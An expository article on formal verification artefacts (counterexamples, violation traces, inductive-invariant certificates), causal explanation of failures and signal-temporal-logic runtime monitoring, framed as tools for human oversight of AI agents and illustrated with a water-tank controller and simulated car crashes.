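# Counterexamples, violation traces and proof certificates as explanations for overseeing AI agents

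## What are counterexamples, violation traces and proof certificates?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to determine whether a computer system does what its designers require. Engineers apply it to processor designs, communication protocols, device drivers and the software in cars and aircraft, where a rare fault can be expensive or deadly and ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought of. Besides a yes or no answer, the tools usually produce an object that a person or a second program can inspect.

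A counterexample is a possible run of the system, found by analyzing a model of the system, that breaks a rule. A violation trace is the record of a real run in which the system broke a rule. A proof certificate is an object that a simple, separate program can check to confirm that the rule holds on every run.

Engineers have long used these objects to find out what their own machines do, and people who supervise learned agents have a similar need. A learned agent uses a trained model to choose its actions, such as a neural network that steers a drone or a language model that can run commands on a computer. Nobody wrote the agent's behaviour line by line, so its supervisors cannot find out what it does just by reading its design.

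### Models, states and rules

Verification starts from a model, a mathematical description that leaves out details that seem irrelevant. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describes the standard form, a Kripke structure. It consists of a set of states, a relation that gives each state's possible next states, and a labelling that lists the facts true in each state. A state is a snapshot of everything the model represents, and a run is a sequence of states in which each can follow the one before.

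A water tank with a pump is a simple example. The level is a whole number from 0 to 5. At each step the level rises by 1 if the pump is on (a full tank stays at 5) and falls by 1 if the pump is off (an empty tank stays at 0). A controller sets the pump for the next step based on the level before the water moves. It turns the pump on if that level is 2 or less and off if it is 3 or more. The tank starts at level 0 with the pump on. A state is a level together with a pump setting, so there are twelve states, and each has exactly one successor. In realistic models, a state has several successors wherever the surroundings might do several things, and a rule has to hold on every run.

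The rule is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers usually write it in a temporal logic, a logic for statements about order and time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals with sequences of steps, and the tank example needs only three of its operators: "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "next" (X). "The level never goes above 3" becomes G(level ≤ 3). "Whenever the level is 3 or more, the pump is off at the next step" becomes G(level ≥ 3 → X pump off). Rules that nothing bad ever happens are called safety properties, and rules that something good eventually happens, such as F(level = 4), are called liveness properties.

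A sensor on a real tank would give a reading like 3.7 at a time measured in seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) suits rules about measured signals because its operators carry time bounds. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. "Always between a and b" holds at time t if the condition is true at every instant from t + a to t + b, and "eventually between a and b" holds if the condition is true at one or more instants in that interval. In one of the paper's examples, a car following another should keep a gap of at least six metres, and if the gap becomes unsafe, it should be safe again within four clock ticks.

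*A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022) describes two translations that people make before any tool runs. They turn the design into a model that the tool accepts, and they turn an informal requirement into a formula. The tool's findings are relative to that model and formula, and a requirement that nobody wrote down goes unchecked.

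### A run that breaks the rule

A model checker is a program that examines every reachable state of a model to decide whether a specification holds. For the tank and the rule "never above 3", the search goes as follows.

| Step | Level | Pump | Reason for the pump setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | on | starting condition |
| 1 | 1 | on | old level was 0 |
| 2 | 2 | on | old level was 1 |
| 3 | 3 | on | old level was 2 |
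| 4 | 4 | off | old level was 3 |

At step 4 the level is above 3, so the search can stop. The counterexample is the run with levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A model checker would print the first three columns, but the fourth comes from somebody who knows how the controller works.

In a branching model, the checker can record which state led to each new state. When it reaches a bad state, it can use these records to trace its path back to the start. This is ordinary graph search. The survey *Counterexamples in Model Checking* covers methods ranging from classical graph algorithms to newer ones that look for small, informative runs.

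Liveness properties need a different sort of counterexample because they have no deadline, so no finite part of a run can violate them. For example, F(level = 5) means "the level eventually reaches 5". After step 4, the tank's levels go 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, and these six states repeat forever. The counterexample consists of the run up to the loop and the loop itself.

Up to the 1970s, verification mostly meant writing a proof by hand from axioms about programs, and even a short program might need a long proof. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Queille and Sifakis in France, replaced the proof with an automatic search. Clarke's EMC model checker still gave no counterexample when a rule about all futures failed. Michael Browne added that feature to another checker, MCB, in 1984. Clarke later said in a lecture that its importance could not be overestimated and that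 some people use model checking only for this feature. In the same lecture, Emerson said that most programs are wrong. He thinks proof-based methods caught on more slowly partly because they gave so little help with finding bugs. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that advocates of model checking, from its earliest successes, presented counterexample traces as a major advantage over deductive proof.

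In *The Birth of Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides, Clarke lists "No proofs!!" and "Diagnostic counterexamples" among the advantages of model checking. He also rejects the complaint that a person who skips the proof misses out on understanding the program, calling it "Bogus!" But his closing list of future challenges includes "Interpreting Counterexamples", so he did not think counterexamples were always easy to interpret. He may also have dismissed proofs too quickly.

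### A proof that the rule holds

The tank's level goes above 3, but a model checker can visit all seven reachable states, find no level above 4 and report that the rule "never above 4" holds. That answer is harder to trust than a counterexample. Anybody can replay a run of five states by hand, but a bare "holds" is only as reliable as the program that printed it. Clarke recounts in his slides that the first implementation of his and Emerson's algorithm was wrong, and that they found this out while demonstrating it to a colleague.

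A certificate removes most of the need for trust. For safety properties, it is commonly an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step, so it always holds. For the rule "never above 4", one such invariant is *the level is at most 4, and at 4 the pump is off*. The check has four parts.

1. At the start the level is 0. That is below 4, so the condition holds.
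2. Suppose the condition holds now and the pump is off. The level is at most 4 and falls, or stays at 0, so the new level is at most 3. Below 4 the condition asks nothing of the pump, so it still holds.
3. Suppose the condition holds now and the pump is on. The level cannot be 4, because at 4 the pump is off. It is therefore at most 3, and the new level is at most 4. If the new level is exactly 4, the old level was 3, and at 3 the controller switches the pump off. The condition still holds.
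4. Whenever the condition holds, the level is at most 4, which is the rule.

This argument covers runs of every length at once without including any particular run, and someone who has never seen the search can check it.

The condition "the level is at most 4" is true in every state the tank reaches, but it is not inductive, so it fails the step check by itself. An induction check covers one step at a time and is based only on what the condition guarantees. The condition allows a state where the level is 4 and the pump is on, and one step later the level is 5. The real tank never gets into that state, because the controller turns the pump on only after an old level of 2 or less, and the water cannot rise from 2 to 4 in one step.

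In *Understanding IC3*, a paper on the model-checking algorithm he invented, Bradley calls the start check initiation and the step check consecution, and says that consecution is the one likely to fail. He calls a state like "level 4, pump on" a counterexample to induction. This is easily confused with an ordinary counterexample, which is a run that starts in the initial state and ends in a breach. A counterexample to induction may be a state that no run ever visits, and it proves only that the proposed condition is too weak.

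The remedy is to strengthen the condition, and the added part can be informative. In Bradley's example, a small program starts x and y at 1, and each step adds 1 to x and the old x to y. The rule "y is at least 1" is true but not inductive, because if x were −1 and y were 1, the next y would be 0. Adding "x is at least 0" repairs the proof and also explains why y never falls. Similarly, the tank clause "at 4 the pump is off" is roughly what an engineer would say if asked why the water stops there. These examples give some support to the idea that proofs help people understand programs, at least when the proof is one line long.

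However, the condition describes the tank's behavior poorly. It allows nine states, but the tank visits only seven, and the condition would also hold for a tank that was always empty.

Certificates from industrial tools are much bigger than one line. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 contest, the first to require every program to support both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts with evidence. For an "unsafe" verdict, a program had to supply a trace that the organisers could replay in a simulator. A "safe" verdict required a second circuit containing an inductive invariant, and a separate checker ran five logical tests on that circuit, including the start and step checks. The competition's 2025 rules (HWMCC) still require both kinds of evidence in the track for bit-level circuits. For the 2024 winner, ric3,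 checking the evidence for all 248 problems it solved added 34% to the running time, and only 2% of that added time went to replaying traces. A machine can therefore check both kinds of evidence in a reasonable time, and traces very quickly. Certificates are harder for a person to check, because the certificate circuit was on average 1.74 times the size of the design it certified, across all the programs.

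(For systems with continuous motion the same job often falls to a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a boundary no run can cross.)

### The same run in a log

The tank's counterexamples and certificate both came from a model, but often nobody has a reliable model of the system. The system may be too large to describe, its supplier may keep the design secret, or it may have learned its behaviour from data. Runtime verification does not require a model. It uses a runtime monitor, a program that reads a system's events as they happen or from a log, and reports when a specification is broken. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) tells his students that the monitor gives a verdict of true, false or unknown after each event.

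Suppose a real tank behaves as the model does, a sensor takes a reading every ten seconds, and a monitor checks "never above 3".

```
09:00:00   level 0   unknown
09:00:10   level 1   unknown
09:00:20   level 2   unknown
09:00:30   level 3   unknown
09:00:40   level 4   false: rule broken
```

These five lines are a violation trace. The levels match those in the counterexample, but the trace records something that happened, provided that the sensor works. The counterexample is only something the model allows, and it may never happen if the model is wrong.

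However, the log records only sensor readings and has no column for the pump. If the pump's switch had jammed in the on position, the log up to the alarm would be identical. The reading at 09:00:50 would distinguish the two cases, because the level would fall to 3 if the controller worked as designed and rise to 5 if the switch had jammed. Bollig calls this problem diagnosis, where an observer has to infer a hidden fault from later events, and in some systems no later event reveals it.

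If the rule had been "never above 4", a monitor without a model of the tank would have printed "unknown" for as long as the tank ran, meaning only that nothing had gone wrong so far. Kenwright and colleagues explain that confirming an "always" rule without a time limit would require knowing an infinite future, so at runtime such a rule can fail but never pass. A time limit lets the monitor settle each occasion by its deadline. Under the rule "once the level reaches 4, it is back at 2 or lower within twenty seconds", the tank only just passes, because going from 4 to 2 takes two steps. A model also helps, because in Bollig's scheme the verdict is "true" as soon as every run that fits both the model and the observations obeys the rule. With the tank's model, the verdict on "never above 4" is "true" from the first reading.

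### Knowing that and knowing why

Counterexamples, traces and certificates may not count as explanations. Baier and colleagues distinguish knowing *that* a system meets or violates its specification from understanding *why* it behaves as it does. A model checker provides the first, with a certificate or counterexample as justification. They argue that understanding why requires causal links between events and outcomes, and that traces and certificates alone give only a "rudimentary understanding".

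In the tank example, the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 show that the tank breaks the rule "never above 3". This happens because the controller's decisions take effect late. At level 2 it decides to keep the pump on, but the water has reached 3 by the time that decision takes effect, so it rises to 4. A reader can find this cause by comparing the run with the controller's instructions, but it is hard to see from the run alone. The run also doesn't determine what to change. An engineer could lower the switching point so that the pump goes off at 2 instead of 3, or make the controller work from the new level. Either change keeps the water at 3 or below. It is also possible that level 4 is harmless and the rule was too strict. Kaleeswaran and colleagues therefore call counterexamples symptoms of faults, and formal theories of actual causality are one attempt to trace the symptom to the fault automatically.

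For the purposes of oversight, an explanation lets a particular person say why a system behaves as it does and what would have to change for it to behave differently. A counterexample or a certificate is material for building such an explanation. How good the explanation is depends on who reads it and how much they already know about the system. Knowing that a system behaves a certain way is still useful without knowing why, as it is for a lift passenger, who only needs to know that the cable holds.

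### Three oversight tasks

How much of the "why" people need depends on their task. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which one or more people monitor its operation and output and intervene when needed. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They say that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it.

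In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy regulator, places human judgement at the design stage, in real-time monitoring and in audits after a decision. The corresponding tasks are approving an agent before use, intervening while it runs, and investigating afterwards. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues instead group overseers by role. They distinguish real-time overseers, developers who watch behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. The last two groups do much of the approving and investigating.

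Pairing certificates with approval, alarms with intervention and violation traces with investigation is too simple, even for the tank. Whoever approves the design learns at least as much from the counterexample, which shows the overshoot before anyone has built anything. The operator who gets the alarm at 09:00:40 has to decide whether to cut the power, but the log at that moment cannot show whether the controller is slow or the switch is jammed. A certificate may also help after an accident. If a certified tank logs a level of 5, the investigator knows that the pump, the sensor or the installed software departs from the model, and can start there.

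These explanations could backfire if people trust them too readily. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong. A "formally verified" label would probably influence people in a similar way, especially those who cannot read the proof behind it.

When the system is a learned agent rather than a tank with twelve states, which oversight tasks each artefact could help with depends partly on whether an approver or an operator can draw the right conclusion from a run or a proof. It also depends on whether anyone can produce these artefacts for systems of that size, and on whether the rules they refer to are the ones people care about.

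## How is a counterexample turned into an account of what went wrong?

The tank's counterexample had only five steps and two columns, but a reader still had to compare it with the controller's instructions to find the fault. Counterexamples from real designs are far bigger. A 200-cycle run of a circuit with 500 signals produces 100,000 values, and a raw trace lists them all without marking the few that matter.

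Kaleeswaran and colleagues give five reasons why engineers struggle with counterexamples. The run is long and cryptic. Many of its states, and many of the variables in a state, are unrelated to the error. Engineers have to work through the run by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes. Finally, the fault is in the model, and the run doesn't show where.

In a review of 116 publications on explaining counterexamples, pictures such as state machines and sequence diagrams were the most common form of explanation (54 publications), ahead of modified traces (35), text (17) and tables, with or without pictures (10). Fewer than half of the publications process the counterexample before displaying it. Of those that do, 38 cut it down, nine add a passing run for comparison and seven generate several counterexamples. Only eight add further information, for example by marking the values that caused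 the failure.

A picture can also mislead. The developers of one railway signalling tool decided against animating the trains because viewers would see two trains on the same stretch of track and mistake that for the error. The developers used sentences instead.

It is hard to tell which of these methods work. Of the 97 publications that evaluate their method, 85 apply it to example cases, which the review classes as anecdotal evidence. Twenty-one compare it with a benchmark, and only six include a user study. In one of those six, 17 developers spent more time on the original counterexample than on a shortened one. That is encouraging, but an engineer reading a shortened counterexample may still not know which of the remaining values caused the rule to fail, and finding out requires a definition of "cause".

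### What counts as a cause

The obvious test for causation, that A caused B if B would not have happened without A, fails when something else would have caused B anyway. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so by this test her throw was not a cause.

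Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causality" that can handle such cases. It starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations that give the value of each from the values of others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores its equation. A set of facts is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The facts and the outcome are both true in the actual case.
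2. The outcome depends on the facts. Some change to the facts makes the outcome go away, possibly with certain other variables set to new values as well.
3. The set is minimal, so no smaller part of it would do.

The other variables in condition 2 form the contingency, which for Suzy's throw is that Billy doesn't throw. The contingency alone could change the outcome, so the definition also requires the outcome to still occur under the contingency when the candidate cause keeps its actual value. In symbols, let X = x be the candidate cause, φ the outcome and W the contingency variables. Then φ must be false after setting X to some x′ and W to w, and true after setting W to w while X stays at x. It must also stay true if only part of W changes, or if other variables return to their actual values. Baier and colleagues distinguish three main versions of the definition, which differ mostly in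 condition 2. In Halpern's most recent version, the contingency variables stay fixed at their actual values.

A longer log from the tank shows why contingencies matter. If the tank keeps running, the level reaches 4 at step 4 and again at step 10. Correcting only one overshoot still leaves the rule "never above 3" violated, so neither is a cause under the obvious test. Both are causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because once either is corrected, the verdict depends on the other.

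Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how much a cause matters. It is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. Each of the tank's two overshoots has responsibility 1/2, and a fact that is not a cause has responsibility 0. According to Chockler, the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

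### Red dots on a trace

IBM built this idea into RuleBase, its platform for verifying hardware. When a rule fails, RuleBase displays the counterexample as a timing diagram and puts red dots on the values that caused the failure. The tank can stand in for a circuit. Take the rule "if the pump is on and the level is at least 3, the next level is at most 3", or G((pump on ∧ level ≥ 3) → X(level ≤ 3)). The dots go here:

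| Step | Level | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | on |
| 2 | 2 | on |
| 3 | 3 ● | on ● |
| 4 | 4 ● | off |

Changing any one of the three marked values would make the run satisfy the rule. If the pump were off at step 3, or the level were 2, the rule's condition wouldn't apply. If the level were 3 at step 4, the rule's requirement would be met. So each marked value has responsibility 1, and the engineer can ignore the other seven values.

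The method does not use the model that produced the trace. Chockler, who helped to develop it, sees two advantages in this. The running time depends only on the size of the rule and the trace, which are small compared with the system. The method can also be added to any model checker, and even works on traces from a simulator. The intended user is a verification engineer who wrote the rule but not the design. Before she passes the failure to the designer, she needs to know which part of a complicated formula failed and when, and the dots are enough to show her.

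The dots are not enough to find the fault. The pump was on at step 3 because the controller had used the old level of 2, but step 2 has no dot. The dots also depend on the wording of the rule. Under "never above 3", the same run gets a single dot, on the last level, which adds no information beyond the alarm. Because the method does not use the model, it relies on runs that no tank could produce. To test the pump at step 3, it switches the pump off and keeps the next level at 4, although the water would have fallen to 2.

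RuleBase goes through the trace once and marks an approximate set of causes, because computing the exact set takes too long for an interactive tool, even on a trace much smaller than the system. Chockler reports that the approximate set matches the exact one on all but contrived examples. Chockler and Halpern (2024) similarly claim that approximate explanations of image classifiers come very close to exact ones on all but very convoluted inputs. A tool can also save time by searching only for causes above a chosen degree of responsibility.

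### The nearest run that passes

Other methods compare the failing run only with runs that the system can actually produce. They follow the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if C had not happened, E would not have happened" is true if E is absent from the most similar possible worlds without C. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) treats each run of a model as a possible world. When a run passes through a set of states C and ends in a bad state, C is a cause if the model has runs that avoid C and all of those nearest to the failing run also avoid the bad state.

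In one example, a motorway runs north past exits A, B and C into a small town, and another motorway leads east out of the town. A driver takes exit B, drives straight east and gets stuck in traffic on access road B. Her directions were north, north, then east the rest of the way. The distance between two routes is the number of steps at which their directions differ. The nearest routes that avoid exit B take exit A or exit C and then go straight east, and each differs from hers at one step. Neither uses access road B, so taking exit B was a cause of the delay. Some indirect routes avoid exit B and still use access road B, but they are further from her route.

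Whether exit B is a cause depends on how the distance between routes is measured. Suppose instead that two routes are closer the longer they stay identical from the start. Suppose also that a street in the town leads south from exit C to access road B. Every route that stays on the motorway past exit B is then equally close, including the one that turns south into the jam, so exit B is no longer a cause. Parreaux and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distance heavily influences the result. They prove that a computer can check a proposed cause in polynomial time for both of these distances, and for a third that counts insertions, deletions and substitutions.

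They also apply the idea to strategies in two-player games, where a strategy fixes a move for every state, much as a trained controller does. A set of states is a cause of defeat if the strategies that avoid it and are nearest to the losing one all win. Checking whether a proposed repair to a losing strategy is as small as possible can be much harder. Under one of their measures of distance between strategies, this check is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

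The tank doesn't work as an example here because its only run fails, so there is no passing run to compare it with. An engineer would first have to decide what could have been different, perhaps by letting the controller's switching point vary. When passing runs exist, just seeing one next to the counterexample can help. The review by Kaleeswaran and colleagues includes a method that finds the passing run most similar to the counterexample, so an engineer can look for the fault among the differences.

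A cause can also be a pattern over time instead of a value or a place. In *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) built a logic for counterfactual statements about such patterns, meant for counterexamples from model checkers and for the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their example is a lift that travels forever between the bottom and middle floors of a three-storey building. "If the lift had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top" is true of this run, because the lift reaches the top wherever one inserts the two moves. Under the same condition, "it would have been at the top two steps after the start" is false, because the two moves could come later, but it is true that the lift *might* have been there.

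An endless run may have no nearest alternative. For example, any run that fits "if the lift had moved up twice in a row again and again, forever" contains infinitely many double moves. Undoing one of them gives a run that still fits but is closer to the original, and this can be repeated without end. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore don't require a nearest run. Their condition is roughly that, beyond some point, every still closer run that fits the "if" part also fits the "then" part. They show that a computer can always decide whether such a statement holds on a given trace. Coenen and colleagues (2022) extended actual causes to rules that compare several runs, such as a rule that two runs differing only in a secret must look the same to an outsider. A counterexample to such a rule is a set of runs, which takes even more work to explain by hand.

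### Why did the car crash?

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) apply these definitions to learned controllers. They use LiteRacer, a simulator in which a neural network steers a car along a track with round obstacles, and treat the network as a black box. When the car crashes, they remove obstacles, rerun the simulation and check whether the same crash happens. They look for sufficient explanations, which are sets of obstacles that reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track and have no smaller subset that also reproduces it.

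That helps an engineer reproduce the failure, but it may not help her prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds necessary explanations. A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles for which removing all of them from the full scene changes the outcome, but removing only some of them does not.

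In one of their scenes the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone are enough to reproduce the crash. An engineer might conclude that removing obstacle 3 would prevent it, but the car still crashes, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together avoids the crash. Those two obstacles could not have caused it by themselves, so they form a necessary explanation but not a sufficient one. (Removing obstacle 6 also avoids this crash, but tells nobody anything.)

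A sufficient explanation helps an engineer produce more crashes. The engineer can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and move everything else to get new test cases, which are valuable when the car rarely fails. A necessary explanation points to a repair. Yaacov and colleagues write that neither can be deduced from the other, but *Sufficient and necessary causation are dual* (Künnemann, 2017) gives an explicit relation between the two kinds of cause. For the car, the two views are compatible. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 from the full scene gives the same scene as putting all the others on an empty track, so anyone who had simulated every subset could read off both kinds of explanation. But 19 obstacles have 524,288 subsets, and someone who knows only that 3, 5 and 6 suffice can't tell that 1 matters.

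To avoid simulating every subset, the algorithm for necessary explanations uses the degree of responsibility as a guide.

1. Run the crash again and list the obstacles that the car observed and that somebody could move.
2. Try a number of random changes to those obstacles (50 in the main experiment) and simulate each one.
3. Keep the sets of changed obstacles that altered the outcome, and drop any that contain a smaller such set.
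4. Give each obstacle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it, and rank the obstacles.
5. Remove the top obstacle, then the top two, and so on until the outcome changes.
6. Search within the removed group for a smaller set that still changes the outcome.

A poor ranking slows the search but doesn't make it wrong. In the worst case, the algorithm removes every obstacle before it starts to shrink the set, so it always finds an explanation unless the track alone causes the crash.

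Yaacov and colleagues tested it on 15 tracks, twelve in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more demanding driving simulator. Each track had 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes. They kept the obstacle that the car hit fixed, to rule out the trivial answer. They compared the guided search with an exhaustive search that starts with the smallest sets. The guided search needed fewer simulation runs on every track, but the savings varied a lot. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it took 97 runs on average instead of 447. On the curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 instead of 340.

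Sufficient explanations also take many runs to find. For 32 LiteRacer crashes, Elimelech and colleagues found that exhaustive search needed a median of 1,152 runs in scenes with 15 obstacles. A guided search with 200 random samples needed 399 and found explanations of the same median size, three obstacles. With 100 samples, the ranking was so poor that the search took 1,261 runs, more than exhaustive search. Skipping the final shrinking step reduced the number of runs to about 200, but the median explanation then had seven or eight obstacles instead of three.

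The second experiment by Yaacov and colleagues tested whether necessary explanations help to find a similar scene without the crash. Their method used a third of its simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in them. They compared it with two other methods. DeCaF learns a model of the system from passing and failing runs and uses it to search for a similar scene that passes. The other method moved obstacles at random and kept the closest scene that avoided the crash. Each method had 400 runs.

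In LiteRacer, the new method and random search both succeeded every time, while DeCaF failed in several cases. None of the methods was perfect in MetaDrive, but the new one had the highest success rate in every setting and succeeded in most cases. Since random search also scored 100% in LiteRacer, success there is not much of an achievement. The clearer benefit is that the new method moved the obstacles less. Among crashes that all three methods solved, its average change was the smallest in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle number. It took about as long as random search, and DeCaF was slower. These are some results for scenes with 19 obstacles:

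| Track | Average change: necessary / DeCaF / random | Minutes: necessary / DeCaF / random |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, wavy, short and narrow | 0.42 / 0.67 / 1.03 | 8 / 15 / 8 |
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, long and narrow | 0.34 / 0.50 / 1.14 | 17 / 23 / 16 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.36 | 15 / 21 / 13 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 0.21 / 0.39 / 0.42 | 7 / 8 / 7 |

Small changes matter for explanation because they leave fewer irrelevant differences for a person comparing the two scenes to consider. However, neither experiment tested whether people understand the crashes better.

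These explanations have two further limits for anyone who has to approve such a car. A necessary explanation guarantees only that this particular crash goes away, because the formal definition also counts the outcome as changed if the car hits a different obstacle instead. The explanation also covers only the obstacles, not the network, so an approver learns that obstacles 1 and 3 matter together, but not why the controller handles them badly or how to retrain it.

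### Does the analyst choose the answer?

All of these causes are relative to a causal model that somebody has to choose. Chockler illustrates this with the broken bottle. Assuming that Billy doesn't throw makes Suzy's throw a cause, but assuming that Suzy doesn't throw seems to make Billy's throw a cause too, and most people would reject that second conclusion. Adding variables for whose rock arrives first fixes the problem. But since the richer model gives a different answer for the same events, a critic could object that the analyst has built the conclusion into the model.

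The car example involves several such choices. If the model records only whether the car crashed, an explanation may reproduce a different crash from the one under investigation. If it records the car's exact path, even the slightest change counts as a new outcome, so no explanation exists. Elimelech and colleagues group crashes by the obstacle hit, and leave the choice of grouping to the user. They also exclude obstacles that the car never observed, because otherwise an obstacle near the finish could appear in the explanation of a crash near the start. The shape of the track is fixed and is an unstated part of every explanation, so a bend that was too tight for the car will never appear as a cause.

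How obstacles are ranked as causes of a crash depends on whether the analysis removes them or moves them. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash for which obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are the only sufficient explanation. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 avoids the crash, so all five have responsibility 1 and can't be ranked. The paper instead scores each obstacle as 1/(1+d), where d is the smallest change in the obstacles' positions that avoids the crash. The five scores are then 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, which puts 7, 8 and 9 on top. Obstacle 8 scores highest because a tiny shift of it is enough, whereas obstacle 0 has to move a long way. Ranking this way also reduced the number of simulation runs needed to find explanations, often substantially, but it requires choosing a measure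 of distance.

Baier and colleagues report a more basic objection from other researchers. The Halpern–Pearl definition is propositional, meaning that it describes separate facts, whereas verification deals with whole runs of systems made of many parts. Those researchers prefer to build a theory of causes directly on traces. Adding variables for the order of events can partly address the objection, but explanations then take more computation, so Elimelech and colleagues left those variables out.

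There are decent replies to the charge that the analyst picks the answer. Some models are worse than others, and once a model is written down, anybody can point out a mistake such as including obstacles that the car never saw. An analyst can also make her uncertainty explicit by using Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility across all the models that a person considers possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Similarly, an operator who sees the tank's alarm and gives even odds to a slow controller and a jammed switch can assign each a blame of 1/2. That figure is only as accurate as her odds and her list of possible causes.

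The best defense of the car's explanations is that they can be tested. Anyone with the simulator can remove obstacles 1 and 3 and see whether the car still hits obstacle 6, whatever their view of causation. If the simulator is accurate, the result reflects the controller rather than the analyst's taste. The red dots on a trace are harder to test this way because some of the altered runs they are based on could never happen. An investigator with only a log from a real crash and no simulator to rerun it can't do the test at all.

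## What does a runtime monitor tell a person about a physical system?

People who investigate physical systems often have a log of a run but can't repeat it. A satellite operator, for example, can't repeat last night's orbit with one component changed. A runtime monitor needs only the log and a specification, which is often an STL formula for measured signals such as speed or water level.

### How close was it?

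A monitor can attach a number to its verdict. The number is called robustness, and it measures how far the signal stayed inside the limit or went past it. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the usual definition, which starts from single conditions. At each instant, "the level is at most 3" has robustness 3 − level, which is positive when there is room to spare and negative above the limit. Longer formulas combine these values:

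- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Always between a and b" takes the smallest value in that interval.
- "Eventually between a and b" takes the largest value in that interval.

On the tank's run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the condition "at most 3" has the values 3, 2, 1, 0, −1. The smallest is −1, so the rule "always at most 3" has robustness −1, which means the tank overshot the limit by one level. Positive robustness means the run obeys the rule and negative robustness means it breaks the rule, but with robustness 0 the run may do either. For example, this run obeys "always at most 4" and breaks "always below 4", and both rules have robustness 0.

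If a rule joins a speed limit and a temperature limit with "and", its robustness is the smaller of a figure in miles per hour and a figure in degrees, so changing the units can change which limit looks critical. Robustness also measures distance from a limit, not lateness. Suppose a rule requires the level in a tank to be 2 or lower at some moment between 40 and 50 seconds. If the level falls from 4 at 40 seconds to 3 at 50, the robustness is −1, even if the water takes another hour to reach 2.

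### Verdicts that have to wait

While the system is still running, the monitor has only the beginning of the signal, so its verdict stays "unknown" until every possible continuation would give the same answer. The monitor can check this by tracking an upper and a lower bound on the final robustness, set by the best and worst possible continuations.

Suppose the rule is that the level must be at most 3 during the first minute, with a reading every ten seconds, and the level is known only to be between 0 and 5. The margin for an unseen reading, which is 3 minus the level, could be anywhere from −2 to 3.

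| Seconds | Level | Worst case | Best case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | unknown |
| 10 | 1 | −2 | 2 | unknown |
| 20 | 2 | −2 | 1 | unknown |
| 30 | 3 | −2 | 0 | unknown |
| 40 | 4 | −2 | −1 | false |
| 50 | 3 | −2 | −1 | false |
| 60 | 2 | −1 | −1 | false |

The monitor can report the breach at 40 seconds, but it could not have confirmed a pass before 60. For an "eventually" rule, it can confirm a pass at once but a breach only at the deadline. Delays add up when one time limit sits inside another. If every level of 4 in the first minute has to be followed by a level of 2 within twenty seconds, a pass may take 80 seconds to confirm. Without a model that predicts what comes next, the monitor can't warn an operator about a missed deadline in time to prevent it.

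The table also shows a weakness that Zhang and colleagues call masking. The best case stays at −1 after the water has gone down, because nothing that happens later can undo the breach. In their example, a car has to stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. It breaks the limit at time 20 and is 5 over by time 30. It is back within the limit at 35, then breaks it again from 40 to 45. The standard monitor stays at −5 from time 30 onwards, so a driver watching it would see neither the recovery nor the second violation.

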